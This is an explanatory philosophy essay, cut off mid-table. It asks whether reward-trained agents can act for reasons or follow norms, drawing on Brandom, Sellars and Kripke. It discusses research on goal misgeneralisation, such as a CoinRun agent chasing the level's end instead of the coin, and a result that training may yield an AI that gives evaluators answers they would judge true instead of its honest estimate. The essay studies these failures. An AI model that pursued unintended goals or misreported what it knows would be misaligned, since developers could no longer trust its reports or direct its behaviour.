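# Whether reinforcement learning agents can have reasons without a practice of justification

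## Reasons, norms and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An engineer writes a rule that scores the program's behaviour, and a training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers have used the method to teach programs to play games and control robots, and AI companies now use it to tune the language models behind chatbots.

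People readily cite reasons when they describe what reinforcement learning agents do, saying that a robot took the left corridor because the right one was blocked, or that a chatbot declined a request because it was dangerous. Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true. One camp, which draws on the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, holds that to have a reason is to have a standing in a social practice where people challenge one another's claims and actions and defend their own, so behaviour shaped only by its consequences never amounts to having a reason. The opposing camp points to animals, which have no such practice and still seem to act for simple reasons, and argues that if learning from consequences is enough for them, it may be enough for a machine.

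The dispute uses both the philosophical vocabulary of reasons and norms and the engineering vocabulary of rewards, values and policies. The two developed separately, and some words, especially "value", have different meanings in each, so it helps to explain each vocabulary on its own before combining them.

### Kinds of reason

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago falsely convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way use this case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised 2024) to distinguish several things that the word "reason" covers.

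A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or belief, whether or not anyone acts on it. Even if infidelity could favour a murder, Desdemona had not been unfaithful, so Othello had no normative reason to kill her. A *motivating reason* is the consideration in the light of which an agent acts. Othello's was that Desdemona had been unfaithful. A *merely explanatory reason* is a fact that explains the action but neither favours it nor guides the agent. Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful explains the killing, and so does his jealousy, but when he deliberates he thinks about Desdemona and what he believes she has done, not about his own state of mind.

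One consideration can play several of these roles at once. If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, that fact favours the tax and may also motivate the finance minister who introduces it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. The normative reason still exists in that case, but she doesn't act on it. So nobody can infer a motivating reason from an action alone, even when the action is right. This is awkward for anyone studying machines, because whether the system did the right thing is usually the easiest thing to measure.

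Merely explanatory reasons matter here because the sceptic about machines suspects that reward supplies no other kind. Alvarez, in an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses experiments in which people choose among identical items and tend to take the one on the right. When asked why, they mention some superior feature of the item they took. Alvarez considers the suggestion that the rightward bias explains the choice without being anyone's motivating reason. On this view, the bias makes the right-hand item look better, and the person chooses it because it looks better.

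On most accounts, a consideration can motivate an agent only if the agent at least believes it. Some philosophers require the agent to know it. Suppose a woman glances at a stopped clock that shows five and leaves for her appointment, and it happens to be five. Her belief is true and she has grounds for it, but it is true by luck, and the fact that it is five does not guide her. Other philosophers reject the knowledge requirement.

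A further condition, popular but more contentious, is that the agent must take the consideration to favour the action. Warren Quinn imagines someone with a brute disposition to turn on radios who sees nothing good about turning them on. He does not seem to be acting for a reason. Against the condition, Alvarez and Way note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some philosophers hold that animals and young children act for reasons although they lack the concepts to represent what they do as good. Whether animals meet the condition depends on what "taking" involves. If it is a belief *about reasons*, few animals will qualify. If it is closer to perception, so that something strikes the agent as a reason, more of them might. The worry about a reward-trained agent is that, like Quinn's man, it has only dispositions to act, even if somebody else has chosen them very well.

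### Norms and regularities

A *norm* is a standard by which conduct can be correct or incorrect, whereas a *regularity* is a pattern that conduct merely fits or does not fit. In Britain, for example, people often shake hands when they first meet. If this is only a regularity, a newcomer who kisses a stranger on both cheeks just slightly lowers the percentage of greetings that fit it. If it is also a norm of etiquette, the newcomer has made a mistake. The regularity no longer holds if enough people stop shaking hands, but a norm can still apply when many people violate it. Half the drivers on a road can exceed the speed limit without casting doubt on what the limit is.

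An agent can act in accordance with a norm without acting because of it. A visitor who puts out a hand to steady herself and has it shaken complies with the norm of shaking hands by accident. Her host acts because of the norm if he offers his hand because that is what one does on meeting a guest. An intermediate case is a person whose parents drilled the handshake into him at the age of five and who has never thought about it since. His training explains why his habit fits the norm, and probably why he has the habit at all, but it is much less clear whether he now shakes hands *because of* the norm. A good part of the debate about reinforcement learning is about agents in his position.

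Standards also apply to things that cannot follow them. A clock that loses ten minutes a day fails a standard that comes entirely from the people who make and use clocks. If any standard counts, almost anything can be subject to a norm, so the interesting question is whether a standard can belong to the agent itself.

Alvarez and Way take another case from Julia Markovits. A man runs into a burning house to help a trapped child escape because he expects praise and a reward. In a sense he acts for the reason that the child is trapped, and he does the right thing, but he does not respond to the child's danger as the moral reason it is. Some philosophers think he lacks the right desire, a concern for the child for the child's own sake. Others think he lacks a kind of knowledge, such as knowing how to treat the fact that the child is trapped as a reason. We can't assume that a reward-trained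 machine is like this man, because he has the reward in mind and runs in to get it. Whether a trained machine has anything of the kind in mind depends on how the training works.

### Three strengths of the question

The question of whether a reward-trained agent can have reasons has three versions, from weakest to strongest: whether it can be subject to norms, whether it can act for reasons, and whether it can hold reasons that it could defend.

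To be subject to norms, an agent must be able to get things wrong by some standard. Reinforcement learning agents easily meet this condition if the standard can be someone else's, as a clock does, but it is hard to say whether they meet it if the standard must be their own. To act for reasons, an agent must be guided by a consideration, so that the absence of that consideration would have led it to act otherwise. This does not obviously require speech. To hold reasons it could defend, an agent must be able to explain why it acted when challenged, see the force of an objection and sometimes back down. Brandom describes this last ability in terms of speakers' commitments (what they have taken on) and entitlements (what they have the right to take on).

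The answer depends not only on whether machines have the most demanding ability, but also on how far each ability depends on the others. If the abilities are separable, it seems possible to accept the two weaker claims and reject the strongest. But a philosopher who thinks that nobody acts for a reason without being able to defend it will hold that an agent that fails the third claim also fails the second. And if there are no norms at all outside a practice of justification, an agent that fails the strongest claim fails all three.

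### How reinforcement learning works

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, by Knoks and Slavkovik, sets out the usual description of reinforcement learning for readers in ethics. In this description, an agent's world consists of *states*. For a robot that carries parcels through an office building, a state is a list of facts the robot can detect, such as "at the junction, parcel on board". In each state the robot can take certain *actions*, such as turning left or right, and each action leads, with some probability, to a new state. The standard set-up assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

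The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and so sets the goal of training. The delivery robot's reward function assigns 1 to reaching the delivery bay with the parcel and 0 to everything else. Reward functions can be more detailed. In an experiment with the video game *Pac-Man* that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, the standard rewards were 10 points for eating a dot, 500 for eating all of them, 200 for eating a scared ghost and minus 500 for colliding with an unscared one.

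A *policy* is the agent's learned mapping from states to actions. The *value* of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from taking that action and continuing from there, with later rewards usually counting for less. "Value" here means a forecast of reward, not a judgment about whether the agent's task is worth doing.

One classic way of learning such values is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis in 1989. The robot keeps a table with a number, Q, for each pair of state and action. The method works, as Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe it, by successively improving these evaluations. After every step the training procedure changes the entry for the action just taken:

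Q ← Q + α(r + γ max Q′ − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q′ is the highest entry in the table for the robot's new state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the entry. The bracket is the error, which is what the step turned out to be worth minus its previous value in the table.

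Suppose the robot stands at the last junction before the bay. A left turn ends the route with a reward of 1, and a right turn leads to a dead end and earns nothing. Every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.1. The first time the robot turns left, it receives 1, and since the route is over, there is no later reward to add. The entry for a left turn becomes 0 + 0.1(1 − 0) = 0.1. After the second delivery it becomes 0.1 + 0.1(1 − 0.1) = 0.19, and after the third 0.19 + 0.1(1 − 0.19) = 0.271. Each delivery closes a tenth of the gap between the entry and 1, so after n deliveries the entry is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 0.9 at the twenty-second delivery.

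The reward also raises the entries for earlier steps on the route. Driving forward in the corridor, one step before the junction, earns no reward itself but leads to a state with a positive entry. With γ at 0.9, the corridor's entry begins to rise on the second trip, because by then the junction's entry has reached 0.1.

| Deliveries made | Turning left at the junction | Driving forward in the corridor |
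|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.0252 |

After enough trips the corridor's entry settles near 0.9, and a robot that always takes the action with the highest entry will drive to the bay from anywhere on the route. But the robot must first find the bay by chance, so engineers make learning agents act partly at random. Watkins and Dayan proved that the entries converge on the correct values under conditions that include trying every action in every state repeatedly and shrinking the learning rate over time.

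### Stored values and predicted outcomes

The robot in this example is a *model-free* learner, which means it chooses actions by their stored values. Its table records a high value for the left turn, but not that the turn leads to the bay. Royal Holloway, University of London, credits Watkins's thesis with showing that an agent could in principle learn optimal control this way, without modelling how the world moves from state to state or what reward to expect.

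A *model-based* learner chooses by predicting and evaluating the outcomes of its actions. Such a robot would store the fact that left leads to the bay and a score for arriving there, then use them at the junction to work out which way to go.

The difference shows if the building's managers move the bay, so that the right turn now leads to it and the left turn earns nothing. In the model-free robot, the entry for turning left shrinks by a tenth with each failed trip. Starting close to 1, it takes seven failures to fall below a half, and it never reaches 0, where the entry for turning right still is. A robot that always followed the highest entry would therefore keep turning left forever. The robot can switch only if it sometimes turns right at random, and only once the entry for turning right exceeds the entry for turning left. The model-based robot needs only one correction to its map. Psychologists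 use a related test on animals, called outcome devaluation, in which they spoil the outcome and watch whether the animal still works for it.

If acting for a reason means acting in light of some fact about what the action will cause, the model-based robot is the better candidate, because it could at least store such a fact. That falls well short of showing that it acts for reasons, since a car's route planner also has a map.

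### How reward trains language models

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a large body of text. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, on these judgements to give preferred responses higher scores. In the usual set-up, a one-point difference in score means a predicted chance of about 73 per cent that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is the reward model's score for the finished response. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable, generally with a penalty for moving the language model too far from its starting point. No human sees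 most of these responses. The training pushes the model towards responses that the reward model predicts people would approve of, and the prediction can be wrong.

For some tasks engineers don't need the raters, because a program can check the answer. A mathematics problem may have a known solution, and code either passes its tests or fails them. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the checker gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. One common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at that problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so training makes the successful ones more probable with a weight of 0.75 and the failures less probable with a weight of 0.25. The simplest checkers look only at the final result, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning earns the same 1 as an attempt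 that reasons well. This matters when someone offers the model's written reasoning as evidence of its reasons. Training with raters and training with a checker both usually adjust the policy directly, and neither uses a table of values like the delivery robot's.

### What the reward does and where it goes

Reward changes the policy during training. The trained agent need not represent it at all.

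The delivery robot's reward of 1 comes from a program that the engineers run while the robot learns. Once it has learned, they can delete that program and freeze the table, and the robot will go on delivering parcels without any reward. The table's entries are forecasts of reward, so they keep a trace of it, but an entry of 0.271 carries no information about what earned the reward or why anyone wanted it. A policy that engineers have trained directly need not keep even a forecast, though a large network might well come to represent what its training rewarded. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network has done so.

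The robot differs from the man in the burning house, who acts in order to get a reward. It turns left because earlier rewards raised a number in its table. The history of reward is therefore an explanatory reason for the turn, much like the rightward bias in the choice experiments. If the robot also has a motivating reason, it is more likely to be one of the facts that its policy responds to, such as that a parcel is on board or that the corridor ahead is blocked.

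As an alternative, Knoks and Slavkovik try treating the reward itself as a reason. They follow textbooks that present the reward as the agent's own goal and, for illustration, treat the reward function as a statement of the agent's self-interest. Much ordinary normative vocabulary then applies. An action is good for the robot if its reward is positive and bad if it is negative. It is the right action if it belongs to the best available policy, even when its immediate reward is negative. For example, waiting for a lift on the way to the bay might be right even if the robot receives a small penalty for it.

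Reasons are harder to express as rewards, even if a positive reward is treated as a reason for an action and a negative reward as a reason against it. An action normally has several reasons for and against it, while the reward function returns one number. Going for a run is unpleasant but good for your health, and these remain two considerations even after you have decided whether to go. Knoks and Slavkovik think it is a worse problem that reasons can differ in kind, as a promise and a harm do, whereas numbers can always be added up. A designer can build the reward from several components, but if the learning rule uses only their sum, the agent doesn't learn from them separately. They therefore object that the only justification a reward-trained agent can offer for what it does is that it maximised the reward, which is uninformative.

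It also matters whose standard the robot is judged by. Suppose an engineer mistakenly gives the reward of 1 for reaching the canteen. The robot learns to carry every parcel there, which is correct according to the reward function, but the people waiting for their post would count every delivery as a failure.

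## The argument that reinforcement alone cannot fix a norm

A robot that carries every parcel to the canteen is making a mistake only if some standard rules the canteen out. Neither its reward function nor anything in its table does so. Ludwig Wittgenstein, Wilfrid Sellars, Saul Kripke and Robert Brandom each developed part of an argument which implies that, however long any program learns from reward, the learning alone never makes one way of going on correct and another a mistake. None of them was writing about reinforcement learning, but their argument has seven steps when applied to it.

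1. A norm makes some conduct correct and other conduct a mistake, which a mere regularity does not do.
2. If following a norm always meant applying an explicit rule, an agent would need a further rule for applying that rule correctly, and so on without end.
3. So agents must be able to follow some norms without applying an explicit rule, and those norms must somehow lie in what agents do.
4. Any finite record of behaviour fits indefinitely many patterns, which disagree about new cases, and the record doesn't make any one of them the standard.
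5. An agent's dispositions settle what it will do in new cases, but not what it should do.
6. Learning from reward supplies only a record of behaviour and rewards, and the dispositions that result.
7. So learning from reward alone does not fix a norm.

Steps 2 and 3 are the regress of rules, and steps 4 and 5 are the problem of many patterns. Only step 6 is about learning from reward.

### The regress of rules

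Sellars opens "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) by arguing that learning a language cannot be a matter of learning to obey the rules for using its words. Obeying a rule, as opposed to happening to do what it requires, involves understanding it, and somebody has to state the rule in some language. The learner would therefore need a second language to understand the rules of the first, a third to understand the rules of the second, and so on without end, so nobody could ever learn a first language.

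Wittgenstein makes a similar point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a signpost. A walker could take the post to mean "go where the finger points" or "go the opposite way". A card explaining how to read signposts only helps a walker who reads the card correctly. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that we show this grasp from case to case in what we call following the rule or going against it. In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom calls the view that all norms are explicit rules "regulism". He concludes that explicit rules rest on norms implicit in practice.

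Suppose the engineers try to give the delivery robot a norm by storing the sentence "Take each parcel to the customer" in its memory. Something must make the robot apply the sentence correctly, so that "customer" covers a colleague who signs on the customer's behalf but not a passer-by who holds out a hand. If the engineers add a second sentence defining "customer", something must make the robot apply that one correctly too. In a machine this chain ends, because a processor executes its basic instructions without looking up further ones. But a basic instruction only causes an event, and we still need to know what makes that event a *correct* execution.

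The regress is no objection to reinforcement learning in itself. If anything, it helps, since by step 3 there must be some way of acting without consulting a rule, and following a policy learned from reward is one. Sellars allows for this. Waggish's blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes his 1974 definition of "pattern-governed" behaviour, which exhibits a pattern because the tendency to produce it "has been selectively reinforced", and not because anyone intends the pattern. His example in the 1954 essay is the dance a bee uses to direct other bees to food. No bee has the dance in mind, but each turn occurs because it belongs to the dance, in the sense that dances of this form helped earlier bees survive.

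So behavior can fall between obeying a rule and fitting it by accident, and a reward-trained robot's behavior could well do so. The robot differs from the children Sellars discusses, though, because they are trained by people who already know the rules, while it is trained by a program that has no such knowledge. The negative argument still has to show that reinforcement does not settle *which* pattern the agent ought to continue.

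### One log, many patterns

Suppose the robot now delivers to a single customer, whose office has the only blue door in the building. It receives a reward of 1 on arrival, and its log records a thousand successful deliveries. Every entry fits both "go to the customer" and "go to the blue door". As long as March isn't over, every entry also fits "go to the customer until the end of March, and to the canteen after that". Nothing in the log excludes this last pattern, though no engineer would take it seriously, and anyone can construct more like it. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering problem, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit a result. He raises it against "regularism", the view that a norm is just a regularity in behaviour.

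In the Q-learning rule, the goal affects learning only through r, the reward just received. Suppose two laboratories build identical robots. One laboratory's program gives a reward of 1 when the customer taps the robot's screen, and the other's gives a reward of 1 when a sensor detects the blue door. As long as the customer always waits at the blue door and taps at once, r has the same value at every step in both laboratories. If the robots also start with the same table of action values and use the same random numbers, they will make the same moves and end up with the same table.

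Then the customer moves to an office with a red door, and both robots drive to the blue one. That is the wrong place by the customer laboratory's standard but the right place by the door laboratory's. Taking the robots apart would not show which standard applies, because there is no difference between them.

A robot with a table might do nothing sensible in the state "customer at the red door" if it has never visited that state, because all the entries for it still have their starting value of 0. A neural network, by contrast, produces some output for any input, so it will continue one pattern or another in cases that its training never included. One proposal is therefore to use the network's own behaviour to choose between the patterns.

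### What a disposition leaves out

Kripke examines that temptation in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and who answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has done so far fits both functions. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes 125 the right answer and 5 a mistake.

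One reply is that the person was disposed all along to say 125. Kripke objects that our dispositions are finite, while addition covers even numbers too long for anyone to take in before dying. People are also disposed to make errors, such as forgetting to carry. If the function someone means is whatever function fits their dispositions, a person who regularly forgets to carry is computing some other function correctly rather than making mistakes in addition. A more basic objection is that a disposition is a fact about what I *will* answer, whereas what I meant by "plus" bears on what I *should* answer now.

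The same goes for the robot. We move the customer, the robot drives to the blue door, and we conclude that it was disposed to go to blue doors. If that disposition were its norm, the robot could not have gone wrong, because wherever it went would have counted as where it was disposed to go. Suppose a wheel sometimes slips and sends the robot into a cupboard. Its disposition is then to go to the blue door except when the wheel slips, so ending up in the cupboard also conforms to its disposition.

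A defender of dispositions will want to count only what the robot would do in normal conditions, with a sound wheel and good light. The restriction is sensible, but a "sound" wheel is one that works as a wheel *should*, so the defender's explanation of a standard already relies on one. Kripke doubts that anyone can specify the normal conditions except by choosing those that yield the right answers. It may still be possible, but the defender has to supply the specification.

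### Experiments where two goals part

AI researchers have built the robot's situation many times, for practical reasons. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned a reward of 10 and everything else earned 0. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it for the test, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

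"Move to the coin" and "move right" had earned the same rewards in training, and the network kept moving right afterward. Langosco and colleagues then found that "move right" described only part of the agent. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which forecasts reward. The critic's forecasts were highest when the agent was touching the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor kept going through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The same rewards had produced different patterns in the actor and the critic, so the agent may not have learned a single pattern.

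Raw success rates are a poor guide to what such an agent is pursuing. In *CoinRun* (2023), a rerun of the experiment, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Another agent, which used the paper's own learning method, went back for the coin. It had continued to learn in the new levels but received no reward information there, so additional reward did not lead it to favour the coin.

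More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, then placed the coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent found coins anywhere in the level. But this variation removes only the rival patterns that somebody has thought of. The rewards in those levels still fit both "go to the coin" and "go to the small round yellow thing".

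Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when reward can separate two goals. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the unintended goal is also best for the intended one. Such levels never give a training signal against the unintended goal, however many of them the agent sees. Other levels distinguish the goals, but if they are rare, training may not correct the agent. Say the customer is away from the blue door in one run out of 200. A robot that always drives to the door then earns an average of at least 0.995 when the best possible average is 1. Engineers who stop training once the robot is within 0.01 of the best will accept it. The paper's general theorem is that the usual kind of training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal whenever the share of distinguishing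 levels is no greater than the shortfall the engineers tolerate.

In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a simulated mouse with standard training reliably went for the cheese, rather than the corner where the cheese usually lay, only when about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished the two goals. When an adversary kept choosing levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, 1 per cent was enough. The method doesn't require anyone to know the rival goal in advance. But it assumes that the reward signal reliably favours the intended goal in levels where the two goals call for different behaviour, so the standard has to be in the reward function before training begins.

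Maze experiments also show how much of the outcome depends on things other than reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents generally favoured shape over colour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some with one goal and some with two in succession, and then observed which of two objects each agent reached first across 276 pairings. They used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score for that agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object it would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage of training also continued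 to influence agents after a second stage with a different goal.

These results count against one reading of the many-patterns argument, on which an agent in new surroundings might do anything. Real networks continue patterns in orderly ways, and Brown and Young could partly predict them from the training history. But the person in Kripke's example also reliably answers 125, and the dispute is over whether such a regularity can establish a norm. Langosco and colleagues say the agent that chose the yellow gem shows goal misgeneralisation "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". That condition depends on what the designers meant, because the experiment itself gives no reason to prefer lines.

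The same problem arises outside mazes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers also want to ask whether the sun was shining, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. The AI might learn to honestly report its own best estimate, or it might learn to give whatever answer a human evaluator would judge true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct, though such training might still produce one.

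### Whose norm the reward function sets

An obvious reply is that although the agent's log is finite, the reward function is a program that returns a number even for cases that have never come up. CoinRun's reward function gives 10 for the coin wherever the coin lies, so it distinguishes "coin" from "right". This is why Langosco and colleagues can say that their agent failed at the task it was trained on, and why they separate goal misgeneralisation from cases in which engineers write the wrong reward. In the customer's building, too, the two laboratories' programs return different rewards as soon as the customer moves.

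The reply is correct, so step 4 has less force against a reward function than against a record of rewards. But the same question arises about the program, because programs can have bugs and computers can break down. Kripke discusses the suggestion that a calculating machine settles what its user means, and answers that a machine malfunctions only relative to the program its designer intended. If a power surge made the CoinRun computer award points for lava, we would call that a fault because the engineers wanted coins. So the reward function fixes the right pattern only in combination with what the engineers intended.

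The resulting norm belongs to the engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which still uses the coin to explain goal misgeneralisation, calls a model misaligned when its goals conflict with its developers' intentions. This is a reasonable definition for people who want to control what they build, but it gives the agent a standard in the way that a clock has one, set by its makers. As the two laboratories show, the engineers' standard can vary while the robot stays exactly the same.

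For the standard to be the robot's own, the robot would have to be related to it in some further way. One candidate is sensitivity to the rule itself, which the philosopher Rowland Stout discusses in *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you*. On Stout's view, a rational agent does something different when the rules are different. Iron that rusts in damp air is sensitive to the moisture, and a rule about rust describes its behaviour, but it would rust as before if scientists printed a different rule in their textbooks.

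A frozen policy fails this test, since it no longer depends on the reward function. A robot that is still learning does better, because a change in the reward function will in time change its behaviour, but only if the change affects rewards the robot actually receives. If the engineers change what the function returns in a situation that never occurs in training, the robot learns what it would have learned anyway. The customer laboratory's program and the door laboratory's differ in what they return in such a situation.

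### Which step each opponent denies

Few philosophers who reject the conclusion also reject the regress. Those who do usually hold that thoughts, unlike sentences and signposts, have content without being interpreted, so a rule in the mind needs no second rule to interpret it. This view blocks step 2, but it does little to help defenders of reward-trained agents, who would first have to show that such an agent has a thought about its task and then explain how reward gave that thought its content.

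A finite record fits many patterns, but David Lewis argues in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that some patterns are better candidates than others because some properties are more natural. Addition is therefore a better candidate than quus for what "plus" means. This gives a good reason to reject "the customer until the end of March". It gives much less reason to reject "the blue door", which is as natural a destination as any. In CoinRun, naturalness may even favour the wrong pattern, since "right" is at least as simple as "coin".

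Dispositionalists deny step 5. They say that what an agent would do in suitable conditions determines what it should do, but they have to describe those conditions without using the standard they want to explain. The experiments so far give them little help, because the results describe what networks do, while the designers decide which answers count as right.

Step 6 is the most promising step to deny. The two laboratories produced identical robots from the same sequence of numbers, but a customer's tap caused each reward in one laboratory and a blue door did in the other. Someone who explains norms by function, as biologists explain what a heart is for, can say that this difference in what the behaviour was rewarded *for* gives the two robots different standards, even though their insides match. As it stands, the argument leaves such facts out of its list of what learning supplies and gives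 no reason to exclude them.

An opponent can also accept all seven steps but deny that they matter much, because they bear on whether an agent has norms and leave open whether it acts for simple reasons. On this view, an animal may go to a water hole because there is water there, whether or not anything makes going there correct by the animal's own standard. Brandom would reject this separation, because he thinks acting for a reason already involves norms.

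Brandom accepts that reinforcement alone cannot fix a norm. He thinks there must also be people who acknowledge norms and treat one another's conduct as correct or incorrect. Stout agrees that rational agency needs sensitivity to rules, but he objects to placing an attitude between the rule and the action. He argues that if the agent responds rationally to the rule by forming an attitude, and the attitude then merely causes the movement, the action itself no longer shows the agent's rationality. He proposes instead that the agent's behaviour is directly subject to a second-order rule to do whatever the first-order rules prescribe. The agent does not have to consult this second-order rule, so the proposal avoids a regress.

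*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), an essay on a philosophy blog, raises a more awkward difficulty for Brandom. A community's practice of correcting its members is also a finite record of behaviour, backed by dispositions. If the many-patterns argument works against the robot, it seems to work against the community too, because every correction so far will fit both "they punish those who miss the customer" and "they punish those who miss the blue door". Brandom sees the difficulty and does not try to reduce norms to behaviour describable without normative words. But he then needs to explain what a practice contains that a thousand rewarded deliveries do not.

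## What the practice of giving and asking for reasons adds

Brandom's explanation starts from a remark about knowledge in Wilfrid Sellars's "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). Sellars says that when we call a state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons", where what counts is whether people justify their claims and are able to (quoted in John McDowell's *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*). He denies that we are describing the state empirically.

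An empirical description of a weather forecaster could include her instruments, the state of her brain and how often she has been right. Saying that she *knows* it will rain also gives her a standing, which means that other people may rely on her word and she ought to be able to back it up. The "space of reasons" is a metaphor for how claims bear on one another. The claim "It will rain tonight" has a place in that space because a falling barometer supports it and it supports bringing in the washing.

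Many philosophers think knowledge requires less than this, and that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can justify it. Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, grants that people sometimes know things they can give no reasons for. But he denies that anyone could always be in that position, because a creature that never treats one claim as a reason for another has no beliefs at all. Machines' strength is often their reliability, but if a trained program labels X-rays more accurately than any doctor, its accuracy shows, on Brandom's view, only that it is a good instrument.

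### The parrot and the speaker

Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" in exactly the circumstances in which a person would say it. Both then have what Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, meaning they respond dependably to red things and differently to other things. Iron also has such a disposition, since it rusts only in damp air.

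The person can also connect the claim to other claims. She treats "red" as following from "scarlet", as implying "coloured" and as ruling out "green", so if somebody says the thing is green, she takes that as contradicting her. The parrot makes none of these connections. It can't infer from its own squawk that something red is nearby, although we can, just as we infer the temperature from a thermometer.

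Brandom draws the same contrast between two siblings. A twenty-month-old who says "The house is on fire" has no idea what would be evidence for this or what follows from it. His seven-year-old sister knows that smoke pouring from the kitchen would support the claim and that, if it is true, the family should get out. This takes only the practical ability to tell what is a reason for what, not a theory of inference.

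The example counts against any agent that has learned only labels, however it learned them. The sister also learned to speak through training, and a parrot that somehow learned what "red" implies and excludes would no longer fit Brandom's example. The example also implies that engineers could not give a machine a language of pure labels first and add the reasoning later, because without the reasoning its outputs would not be claims about anything.

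### Commitments, entitlements and challenges

A speaker takes on a *commitment* by making a claim, and an *entitlement* is the right to take on that commitment. Brandom explains in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* that when a speaker asserts something, she licenses other people to repeat it and accepts responsibility for justifying it if someone suitably challenges her.

Inference passes these statuses from one claim to others. Some inferences preserve commitment. If all the yachts in the harbour are sloops, someone who says a certain yacht is in the harbour is committed to its being a sloop, even if she doesn't know it. Other inferences preserve only entitlement. A red sky at sunset entitles a sailor to predict fine weather but does not commit him to it, since the barometer may be falling. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other.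 A man who says he will work in his office all day tomorrow and that he will drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon is committed to both claims but entitled to neither.

Brandom emphasizes that people can hold incompatible beliefs. If a belief were simply an internal state that caused certain behaviour, he argues, it would be hard to see how this could happen, because the two beliefs would have to cause incompatible behaviour. Defenders of causal theories can reply that beliefs only make behaviour more likely, though Brandom considers this qualification ad hoc. A theory that treats beliefs as commitments doesn't need it, since nothing prevents a person from making two promises she can't both keep.

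A competent speaker may make a claim without first justifying it. The claim has a *default entitlement*, which lasts until somebody challenges it with an incompatible claim of at least equal standing. Without some default of this kind, every reason would need an earlier reason and no conversation could start.

### A worked score

Brandom calls keeping track of all this *scorekeeping*. Suppose Ann and Ben work in the delivery robot's building and disagree about where the customer is, while their colleague Cal listens and keeps score. Cal assumes that nobody can be in her office and in Leeds at once, and that hearing someone's voice behind a door is normally a good reason to think that person is there.

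| Move | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann asserts that the customer is in her office | Committed to this, and so to the customer's being in the building. Entitled by default | No commitment. Entitled to repeat Ann's claim on her authority |
| 2. Ben challenges Ann by saying that the customer is in Leeds | Same commitments. No longer entitled by default, so she owes a reason | Committed to the customer's being in Leeds, and so to her being out of the building. Not entitled by default, because Ann's claim already stands against his |
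| 3. Ann defends her claim by saying that she has just heard the customer's voice through the door | Also committed to having heard the voice, and entitled to that by default. Entitled again to her first claim, which the voice supports | Same commitments. Still owes a reason |
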